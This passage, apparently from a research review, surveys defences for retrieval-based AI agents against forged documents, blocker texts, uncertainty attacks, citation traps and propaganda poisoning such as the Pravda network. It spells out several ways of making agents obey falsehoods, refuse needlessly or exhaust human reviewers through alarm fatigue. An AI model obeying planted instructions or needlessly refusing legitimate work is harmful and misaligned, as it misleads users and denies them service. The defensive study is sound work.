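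These results come from attacks that forged one document in ten, and most of the other nine were of little use. On average, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 31% of the documents for Natural Questions and 26% of those for RealtimeQA. Some of the rest may have given it in other words, but typically only two or three documents in ten would have supported the right answer. The guarantees apply to the documents left after the first step. If three honest documents and one forged document remain, a quarter are forged, which exceeds the limit of one fifth.

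To test attacks with several forged documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant documents with reworded copies of relevant ones. With four of the ten documents forged, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Both figures are probably higher than they would be with an ordinary search, which rarely returns so many relevant documents.

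### Sampling from a longer list

Fifty documents have about a quadrillion subsets, too many to check, so for longer lists ReliabilityRAG draws random samples of *m* documents, with higher-ranked documents more likely to be drawn. The model answers the question from each sample, and the software looks for the largest set of samples whose answers agree.

If the forged documents together carry a share *η* of the total weight, each draw avoids them with probability 1 − *η*. A whole sample is clean with probability (1 − *η*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The guarantee needs most of the samples to be clean, so this probability has to exceed one half. To get a clean majority with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough to draw

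$$T \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\left((1-\eta)^m-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

samples. The table works this out for *η* = 0.2 and a 95% chance of a clean majority.

| Documents per sample, *m* | Probability that a sample is clean | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 77 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 10,402 |
| 4 | 0.41 | no number is enough |

A sample size of three meets the condition but is impractical because the model would have to answer the question thousands of times. The formula is conservative, but a more exact calculation still gives about 4,700 samples. Larger samples let the model combine facts from several documents, but they also let each forged document corrupt more answers. The groups of sensor readings in the previous section had the same weakness.

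Shen and colleagues used twenty samples of two documents each. If forged documents carry a tenth of the weight, the formula guarantees about a 98% chance that most samples are clean. If forged documents carry a fifth of the weight, the guaranteed chance falls to 54%.

An attacker's share of the weight can be very different from their share of the documents. In these experiments, each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The top document out of fifty therefore had about 10% of the weight, more than the bottom 25 combined (about 7%). In one test, ReliabilityRAG still did fairly well with 40% of the documents forged, but the forged documents were the twenty lowest-ranked and had less than 4% of the weight.

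A single forged document at the top was much more effective than expected from the calculation. Its weight was about a tenth, as in the example with the 98% guarantee. Yet when Mistral-7B answered RealtimeQA questions, the final selection included the forged document for 61% of questions when it was at the top, 12% when it was at position 25, and 0.8% when it was at position 50. Some of these cases were harmless, because a sample can include a forged document and still give the right answer. But accuracy was 55% with the forged document at the top, compared with 72% with it at the bottom.

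Shen and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant documents. Once the software drops them, the forged document has a much larger share of the remaining weight. A defender using the formula should therefore estimate *η* among the documents that answer the question.

### What three newer methods guarantee

Three defences from 2026 turn documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so they can again use geometric versions of the median. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a typical combination of documents. Quan and colleagues discard documents that lie far from the majority, whereas *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discards documents that are suspiciously close together.

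| Method | What it guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PRA-RAG | The combined representation of the documents moves by no more than a calculated angle | More than half of all possible combinations of documents are free of forgeries |
| RAGSentinel | All the selected documents are honest | Fewer than half are forged, and they lie far from the honest ones |
| GuardRAG | Nothing, since it has only test results | |

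PRA-RAG forms every combination of, say, three documents out of eight. It represents each combination as a single vector and picks the one that is closest to more than half of the others. The model then receives a weighted average of the documents in that combination.

The guarantee's condition on combinations allows only one forged document in eight. Eight documents have 56 combinations of three. One forged document leaves 35 of them clean, or 63%, but two leave only 20, or 36%. The main experiments forged 20% of the documents, or 1.6 in eight, so whether they would meet the condition depends on whether one or two of the eight were forged.

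The guarantee also covers only an angle, not the correctness of the answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the certified limit under one attack averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. No theorem in the paper links a smaller angle to a correct answer, and the measurements don't show a reliable link either. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B had a lower limit than Vicuna-7B (0.95 radians compared with 1.87), but the same attack succeeded against it 9% of the time and never against Vicuna-7B.

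None of the tested attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded more than 9% of the time, but the system can still answer incorrectly when an attack fails. With Mistral-7B, planted documents succeeded 1–3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9–24% against RobustRAG, yet RobustRAG answered more questions correctly on all three question sets. On HotpotQA, RobustRAG answered 56% correctly, compared with 37% for PRA-RAG. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG did better on both measures.

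**RAGSentinel** gives a separate model the question alone, then the question with each document in turn, and records how each document shifts the model's internal state. It subtracts the average shift from each one, finds a robust centre of the results, and keeps the documents nearest that centre, up to half of the total.

The theorem behind it guarantees a perfect selection only under severe conditions. After the subtraction, the shifts add up to zero, so the honest documents can share a clear direction only if the forged ones lie far away on the other side. With one forged document among ten, the conditions require its distance from the average to be more than 11 times the distance between the two most different honest documents. A defender can't check this without already knowing which document is forged.

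The evidence for RAGSentinel comes mainly from its tests. When one document in ten was forged, three kinds of attack succeeded 3–11% of the time. Attackers who knew the method but had no access to the separate model succeeded only slightly more often, for example 11% instead of 8% of the time on HotpotQA. Without an attack, the defence did not reduce accuracy in one setting but reduced it by 15 points in another. When four documents in ten were forged, still short of a majority, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

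Forged documents that push the same false answer tend to resemble one another more than honest documents do. GuardRAG retrieves twice as many documents as usual, removes near-identical copies and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the group that scores highest for relevance, size and similarity among its members, provided that group has at least three documents. GuardRAG thus applies the earlier argument that too much agreement can be a bad sign, whereas ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest group that agrees.

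Jiao and colleagues compared how these approaches performed when three or five of ten candidate documents were forged. The table shows the attack's average success rate across three question sets.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 forged | GPT-4o, 5 forged | Llama-2-13B, 3 forged | Llama-2-13B, 5 forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 17% | 41% | 15% | 40% |
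| GuardRAG | 6% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

When five of ten retrieved documents are forged, the honest ones are no longer a majority, so neither RobustRAG nor ReliabilityRAG has a guarantee. In this setting, ReliabilityRAG made GPT-4o easier to fool than it was with no defence, probably because the forged documents formed the largest consistent set and ReliabilityRAG discarded the honest ones.

GuardRAG's results look much better, but they depend on the forged documents being similar to each other. An attacker who knew the defence and chose less similar documents succeeded 23% of the time. One or two forged documents are also too few to form a group that GuardRAG would delete. Majority methods are roughly the reverse, since they work when few documents are forged and fail when most are. An agent doesn't know in advance how many of its documents are forged, so it can't tell which defence would work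 better.

Honest sources can also agree closely. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct documents, without any attack, GuardRAG removed more than a third of the honest documents and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker might exploit this by planting paraphrases of correct documents so that the defence removes accurate information.

### Resisting one attack but not another

Tests so far have covered only a few kinds of forged document. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the kind of forgery. They collected 638 claims about subjects such as politics, health and history, and gave fact-checking systems three documents about each. The systems had to choose one of six labels, ranging from true to false and including "uncertain".

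The researchers replaced one, two or all three documents with four kinds of forgery. The first was a fluent invented passage. The second was a passage written to support a chosen wrong label, as in PoisonedRAG. The third was a genuine article with decisive details changed, such as a date, a dose or a name. The fourth was an instruction to the system to ignore the other evidence. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct labels from GPT-5.4 when one of the three documents was forged.

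| Fact-checking method | No attack | Invented passage | Case for a wrong label | Altered genuine article | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 50.2 | 46.2 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| RAFTS (argues both sides first) | 51.7 | 27.3 | 14.1 | 9.2 | 22.3 |
| SAFE (checks each fact separately) | 49.2 | 32.9 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 27.1 |
| STEEL (weighs evidence in stages) | 53.9 | 44.2 | 35.9 | 32.9 | 52.5 |

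STEEL's score barely changed with the injected instruction but fell 21 points with the altered article, even though two of its three documents were still unaltered. Tests with only injected instructions would have made it look almost immune to attack. The best method also depended on the attack. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single direct judgement did best against invented passages and altered articles, RAFTS against arguments for a wrong label, and STEEL against injected instructions.

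Choosing among six labels is difficult, and even without an attack the systems were right only about half the time. Many of the errors were near misses. On altered articles, RAFTS scored 9% for exact labels but 61 out of 100 on a scale that gives partial credit for a neighbouring label. Without an attack, it scored 83 on that scale.

Wang and colleagues didn't test RobustRAG or any of the later aggregation methods. RobustRAG's certificates would hold for all four kinds of forgery, because they cover documents with any content. The other methods are more vulnerable. An article with one altered date has almost the same overall meaning as the original, so PRA-RAG could certify a tiny shift even though the answer becomes wrong, and GuardRAG might group the altered article with honest ones. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in a model's internal state even when the text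 disguises it well. Altered articles would be a good test of that argument.

### Forgeries that contradict nothing

ReliabilityRAG has a more specific gap, because both of its guarantees hold only if forged answers contradict honest ones. Shen and colleagues justify this condition by the attacker's goal, since someone who wants the system to recommend their product needs an answer that differs from the honest ones. But an attacker who wants to make the system stop doesn't need a rival answer. "I don't know" doesn't contradict "Everest", so the checker should not mark a conflict between them.

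The method's first step closes part of this gap by dropping documents that lead the model to answer "I don't know". Shen and colleagues added this rule to deal with irrelevant search results, but it should also remove a blocker document that makes the model say it lacks information. Because the model reads each document alone at this stage, the blocker can't affect the answers from the others.

The method might not filter out other kinds of refusal. A document could lead the model to reply that experts disagree, or that it can't help with this request. Neither reply is "I don't know" or contradicts "Everest", so the document could join the largest consistent set. In the last step, the model would read it together with the benign documents and might refuse to answer. This is an inference from how the method works. The attacks Shen and colleagues describe are meant to cause wrong answers, not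 refusals.

Their closest experiment used a forged document with an instruction to answer "A or B", where A was the right answer and B a wrong one. The checker rarely flagged this document, because "Everest or Fuji" doesn't clearly contradict "Everest". When placed at the top of a list of fifty, it got into the final selection for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary forgery. Yet accuracy was slightly higher, at 58% instead of 55%, because the model usually gave the answer that the genuine documents supported. A forgery can evidently get past the checker by not contradicting anything, but the harm it then does depends on how it affects the model's response to the final prompt. A text designed to cause refusals might do more harm than a vague answer.

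PRA-RAG is the only method here with published results against blocker documents, which succeeded in at most 8% of cases across six models and three question sets. With GPT-5 mini, accuracy was 4–8 points lower under attack than without one. Tan and colleagues do not report how often the same blockers succeed against an undefended system, and earlier blockers had transferred poorly to larger models, so it is unclear how much of the low success rate is due to the defence.

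ReliabilityRAG could probably detect this kind of forced stop with information it already has. If most of the separate answers name Everest but the final reply is a refusal, something in the combined prompt must have caused the refusal, and the software could instead return the answer the documents agreed on.

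## The trade-off between being stopped and being fooled

If an agent requires more agreement before it acts, an attacker needs more forgeries to fool it but fewer to stop it. Counting votes shows how much protection against one failure the agent loses by adding protection against the other.

Suppose an agent asks *n* sources whether an update is safe and installs it only if at least *q* of them say "safe". Assume for now that honest sources are always right. If the update is unsafe, every honest source says so, and the attacker has to forge *q* approvals to get it installed. If the update is safe, every honest source approves it. To block it, the attacker has to leave fewer than *q* approvals, which takes *n* − *q* + 1 forged objections. The total doesn't depend on *q*:

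$$q + (n - q + 1) = n + 1$$

With ten sources, the total is always 11.

| Approvals required, *q* | Forgeries needed to install an unsafe update | Forgeries needed to block a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

A more elaborate rule can't raise the total above *n* + 1. Suppose a fixed rule installs the update when all *n* sources report "safe" and refuses when they all report "unsafe". If the reports change from "unsafe" to "safe" one at a time, the decision must switch to installing at some change, say the *k*th. An attacker can therefore get an unsafe update installed by forging those *k* reports. Just before the switch, the agent still refused with *k* − 1 "safe" reports, so an attacker can block a safe update by forging the other *n* − *k* + 1. Together these two attacks take *n* + 1 forgeries, and other attacks may take fewer.

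A weighted vote has the same limit. One forgery can fool or stop an agent that follows a single trusted source, though following one source may still be a good choice if it is much harder to forge than the others. Otherwise, the only way to improve both kinds of protection is to add sources. With 19 sources and a required majority of ten, an attacker needs ten forgeries either to fool the agent or to stop it, if each source has to be forged separately.

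Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants face the same choice as designers of radios that pool their findings. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, divide the failures of such systems into two main types, not acting when needed and acting when not needed. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes letting either of two devices shut the plant down as the "safe" arrangement, though one fault can then cause a needless shutdown. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a majority vote among three devices as tolerating both kinds of failure. Engineers usually calculate these risks for random faults, whereas an attacker chooses which devices fail and when.

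### When honest sources err or stay silent

Mistakes by honest sources reduce the number of forgeries an attacker needs. If *a* honest sources wrongly approve an unsafe update, the attacker needs only *q* − *a* forgeries to get it installed. If *b* honest sources wrongly object to a safe update, the attacker needs only *n* − *q* + 1 − *b* forgeries to block it. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1 − *a* − *b*. With the error rates used earlier (passing 80% of safe updates and 10% of unsafe ones), ten independent scanners make on average one mistake on an unsafe update and two on a safe one, which lowers the total from 11 to 8.

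The next table gives the resulting error rates for these ten scanners, first with no attack and then with two of the ten forged.

| Approvals required | Unsafe updates installed, no attack | Safe updates blocked, no attack | Unsafe updates installed, two forged | Safe updates blocked, two forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 19% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 20% |
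| 9 | under 0.001% | 62% | under 0.001% | 100% |

An agent that requires nine approvals is almost impossible to fool, but it blocks 62% of safe updates even when nobody is attacking it, so its users would probably switch the check off.

Sources can also fail to answer. Suppose the agent requires six approvals out of ten and three honest scanners return nothing. If it counts the missing reports as objections, an attacker needs six forgeries to fool it and only two to stop it. If it counts them as approvals, the attacker needs three to fool it and five to stop it. If it ignores them and asks for a majority of the remaining seven, either attack takes four. The total is eight in each case, so choosing a different one of these rules makes one attack harder only by making the other easier.

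An attacker may find it easier to silence a source, for example with a blocker document, than to forge its verdict. If an agent follows the majority of ten scanners and ignores missing reports, an attacker who silences six honest scanners needs only three forged approvals for a majority of the remaining four, rather than the six needed when all ten answer.

### Attacks on reported confidence

An agent that relies on a single model has no votes to count, but it may still have a threshold for the model's uncertainty. According to *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), agents may respond to high uncertainty by searching for more documents, calling a tool, reconsidering their work, asking for help or passing the task to a stronger model. An attacker can trigger these steps needlessly by raising the reported uncertainty, or prevent them by lowering it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*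 (2026) warns that attackers might manipulate uncertainty thresholds to get past safety filters.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) named the two attacks. An overconfidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty, so people or other software trust predictions they should question. In one of the paper's examples, police officers monitoring a crowd trust a count that is too low. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty, so people disregard good predictions or spend time checking them. A doctor might have to re-examine scans that the software had read correctly.

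The paper tested only overconfidence attacks, on networks that recognise images. Slight changes to the pixels lowered the reported uncertainty without making the networks less accurate. Another test mixed 600 images of kinds the networks had learned with 900 of unfamiliar kinds. With a good measure of uncertainty, the system rejects the unfamiliar images first, but under strong attacks it began to reject the familiar ones first.

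The least robust method measured uncertainty by how much five networks disagreed. This may be partly because all five read the same altered image, so an attacker has to forge only one observation to influence all five outputs. However, the attacker in these tests had full access to the networks, which is much more than the ability to plant a document.

The underconfidence attack remained theoretical in that work, according to the follow-up *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested the attack on language models that state their confidence as a percentage. Changing the prompt slightly without altering its meaning, or adding a few words, lowered average confidence by up to 30%. A drop of that size would take an agent from 95% confidence to about 67%,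 well below the 90% it needs to install an update. Most of the defences they tried had no effect or made matters worse.

Many of the attacks also changed the model's answer. In the worst setting, every answer that had been correct became wrong. An attempt to make an agent hesitate can therefore mislead it. But the tests used older models, mainly GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker altered the user's question or the developer's instructions, which someone who controls only web pages or tool replies can't do.

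### When a check gives no verdict

A system fails open if it proceeds when a safety check gives no verdict, and fails closed if it stops. The package scanner described earlier fails open if the surrounding software treats a refusal as "nothing found". Attackers can also slow down the safety checker. *From Shield to Target* notes that limiting the checker's work then forces a choice between failing open and failing closed.

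If verdicts go missing by accident, the agent can decide whether to install an update without one by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. With a prior of 0.8 that an update is safe, failing open installs one unsafe update for every four safe ones. It is the better policy if installing an unsafe update does less than four times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

This calculation no longer holds if an attacker causes the missing verdict. Suppose the scanner accidentally returns no verdict for 1% of safe updates, and an attacker blocks its verdict for every unsafe one. A missing verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 and lowers the probability that the update is safe from 0.8 to about 0.04, so the agent should stop. But if the agent always stops when a verdict is missing, someone who wants to block safe updates only has to disable the scanner.

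Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, made this choice for its own products after two global outages in late 2025. A failed update to a machine-learning classifier that detects bots caused the first. The company's systems now try to "fail stale" by returning to the last working configuration. If that isn't possible, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot detector fails open, because Cloudflare would rather let some bots through than take its customers offline.

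For the agent with the update, failing stale would mean keeping the version it already has. This is a good choice if the update adds a feature, but dangerous if it fixes a security hole the attacker wants to use.

### Handing the decision to a person

An agent can partly get around the voting limit by referring doubtful cases to a person. Suppose it installs an update with nine or more approvals out of ten, rejects it with one or none, and asks a person about everything in between. An attacker now needs nine forgeries to make the agent install an unsafe update and nine to make it reject a safe one, for a total of 18 instead of 11. However, the attacker needs only two forgeries to send any update to the person, so the protection depends on how many cases that person can handle and how well.

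In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco caused a spike in requests for help from Waymo's driverless taxis, although nobody was attacking the system. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. The requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

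Waiting times rise steeply before a review team reaches its limit. In the simplest queueing model, a team that can handle 100 requests an hour takes an average of 1.2 minutes to answer when 50 arrive per hour, 6 minutes at 90 and an hour at 99. An attacker therefore needs to add only enough requests to use up the team's spare capacity.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. If this information is reliable, it reduces the number of requests without making the cars easier to fool, but it is also another input that must be protected from forgery.

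Attackers can also exploit the part of a system that decides who handles each case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that send each case to a model or to one of several experts. By slightly altering the inputs, an attacker could send cases to the wrong expert or overload a chosen one, perhaps an accomplice who charges per case. The paper's defence comes with guarantees that the system still assigns cases well despite small changes to the inputs. It can't help experts who receive more genuinely difficult cases than they have time for.

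People who receive many approval requests also stop reading them carefully, which is known as alarm fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

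The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic check. But Anthropic's ordinary users don't appear very attentive either, since they approve 97% of such requests. They are more critical of larger decisions, and reject 39% of the agent's plans.

These figures give a rough idea of how strongly a person's approval indicates safety. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise the probability that an update is safe from 0.80 to 0.82. An attacker who can easily trigger referrals could weaken this evidence further by sending many harmless ones first, so that the reviewer has stopped paying attention by the time the dangerous one arrives.

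An automatic check doesn't tire, but it has its own trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how an earlier version of the company's check performed. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Attempted data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
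| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a task with 100 checked actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block eight or nine of them. With both stages, about two tasks in three would have no false blocks, if the errors are independent. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers to get far fewer interruptions. The rates in the middle column are uncertain because they come from only 52 real actions, while the rates for data leaks come from 1,000 synthetic examples.

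When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it hands over to a person. If nobody is there, the software ends the run. These limits protect against an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous, but an attacker might be able to force a stop by steering the agent into three blocked actions in a row.

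### The Potemkin study

The voting limit applies to one agent with a fixed set of sources, so it doesn't predict whether a model that is harder to fool than others will also be easier to stop. Zhan and colleagues made a claim of this kind in April 2026, using a test system they built called Potemkin, which sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies. They tested two attacks in more than 11,000 runs with five models from 2024 and concluded that resistance to one "often increases vulnerability to the other".

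The first attack planted false passages. Agents had to judge 150 claims from a fact-checking collection as true or false, using ten search results for each. The researchers forged one, three or five of the ten. On average, agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time without an attack, 40.2% with one forged result, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. These rates leave out runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict, so they don't measure forced stops.

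A majority vote would have withstood one forged result in ten if the other nine had been genuine and relevant. The agents evidently didn't weigh the results that way, or too few of the genuine ones settled the question. Writing style also mattered. Falsehoods in the neutral tone of a news agency succeeded 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for those in a formal academic style and 36.9% for rumours.

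Agents also wrongly rejected true claims more often when the wording was cautious. They rejected 14.5% of true claims phrased as "results suggest" and 6.8% of those phrased as "results prove", while cautious wording didn't make false claims much easier to detect. An attacker might therefore suppress a true report by making it sound tentative. However, the percentages imply only about 15 claims per model in each condition, so the difference is roughly ten errors against five in total.

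The second attack was a navigation trap. Agents reviewed the literature on a topic by following references through a collection of 9,878 real papers. The researchers had added fake papers to the collection that cite one another in circles. Each agent could make at most ten tool calls. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong verdict when half the search results were forged, and how often it entered a trap. The last column covers only runs in which the agent opened at least one paper and followed its references.

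| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered a trap, all runs | Entered a trap, engaged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

Once inside, most models spent between 44% and 73% of their visits on fake papers. Convincing fakes attributed to prestigious venues trapped 55.4% of runs, compared with 26.4% for fakes with obvious flaws.

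### Are the two kinds of robustness opposed?

The apparent conflict between the two kinds of robustness depends heavily on Llama 3, which had the lowest rate of trap entry but only a middling rate of wrong verdicts. Llama 3 engaged with the papers in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered a trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such a model as untested rather than robust.

Among the other four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and Qwen2.5 worst on both measures across all runs. The two rankings differ only in the order of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness are correlated. But four models are too few to be sure, because two random rankings of four would match at least this closely one time in six.

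The researchers repeated both tests on five newer models, with up to 100 runs per model for each attack.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered a trap | Share of visits spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

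Zhan and colleagues read these results as further evidence that the two abilities are separate, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false beliefs best but still entered 58% of the traps. This shows that a model can be good at one task and mediocre at the other. Compared with the other models, though, the two that best resisted false beliefs also did best on traps, and they wasted the least effort once inside one. The other three models rank in the opposite order on the two tasks. Overall, the rankings agree moderately, but random rankings of five models would agree at least this well more than one time in five.

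The study's other main argument for independence comes from a program trained to predict which attacks of one kind would succeed, then tested on the other kind. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that different features make each kind of attack succeed, such as writing style for false passages and the number of tool calls for traps. The scores don't show whether a model that resists one kind of attack tends to resist the other.

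Both attacks also exploit trust. An agent that enters a trap has trusted a fake paper enough to follow its references, so a more sceptical agent should do better on both tests. The trade-off should appear instead when scepticism makes an agent reject genuine material, as in the earlier finding that a model with good safety scores was easy to jam.

The same study did find this drawback in a small test of two defences. One filtered out improbable text, and the other told agents to examine tool replies critically.

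| Defence | False-passage attacks that succeeded | Trap attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 48.5% | 83% |
| Filter | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Critical instructions | 14% | 0% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 0% | 58% |

The defences stopped every trap, but they also rejected genuine tool replies, which made agents fail many ordinary tasks. Relaxing the filter's threshold raised the agents' completion rate from 48% to 58%, still 25 points lower than with no defence. Zhan and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and at least one result is odd, since agents completed more tasks with both defences than with either alone.

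## Provenance, source independence and outside checks

Adding sources makes an agent harder to fool and harder to stop, but only if an attacker has to forge each source separately. Suppose an agent finds ten documents about an update, and seven of them reprint the same news agency story. An attacker who forges that story controls a majority of the documents but only one of the four origins. A majority rule would still work if the agent counted origins instead of documents, but to do that it has to know which documents share an origin.

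### Why identities are hard to count

Counting websites or user accounts is a poor way to count independent sources, because one person can open many of them. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that when computers in a network don't know one another and have no central authority, one participant can always pose as several. The only exceptions require assumptions about equal resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic.

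A simple identity test shows why those assumptions matter. Suppose each participant must solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour. An attacker whose machines are ten times as fast can solve ten puzzles in that time and pass as ten participants. If the participants don't all have to work at the same time, even one ordinary computer can pass the test repeatedly under different names.

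According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks. An authority would give each participant exactly one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check identities by hand or in person, which is slow and costly, and the authority also has to find and cancel stolen certificates.

No authority certifies everyone who publishes on the web, and certificates alone wouldn't make sources independent, because two certified newspapers can reprint the same false story. For a guarantee about forged sources to hold, two documents should count as separate only if the attacker would have to corrupt each one separately.

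### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Researchers disagree on how many sites it has. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, counts 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a count of 150 sites by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found links to 162 sites.

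The Pravda network has far fewer original sources than sites. NewsGuard says that the network produces no original content. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* lists the outlets it copies most often, including the state news agencies TASS and RIA and the broadcaster RT. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in February 2026, more than twenty of the network's sites published the same unsupported story about a call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister. The articles were in different languages, so a filter that looks for matching text would probably have missed the copying.

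Copies also reach an agent through more reputable sites. DFRLab found 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. An agent that ignores Pravda sites but trusts Wikipedia could still pick up a claim whose source is a Pravda site.

A separate Russian operation planned to create that kind of variety. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks, all meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A plan for Germany alone called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them.

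Propaganda can also enter a model through its training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These counts don't show that any model learned from the pages. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, yet the lab couldn't get Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of their content. A developer can block a site from search results at any time, but removing its content from a trained model is much harder.

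### How much the network affects chatbots

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this, arguing that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Its own test put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site.

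Three tests from 2026 used newer models. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, put 30 questions to six chatbots. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered.

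| Test | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda claims, from widely debunked to very obscure | 5% supported it |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | about 25% failed to debunk it clearly |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation | about 17% supported or amplified it |
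| GDI, October 2026 | Pro-Kremlin claims with little or no mainstream coverage | about 70% repeated it, and 20% (Claude) or 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. In the 2025 study, almost all of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. Such topics are called data voids, which *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes as subjects on which a search returns few results from legitimate sources.

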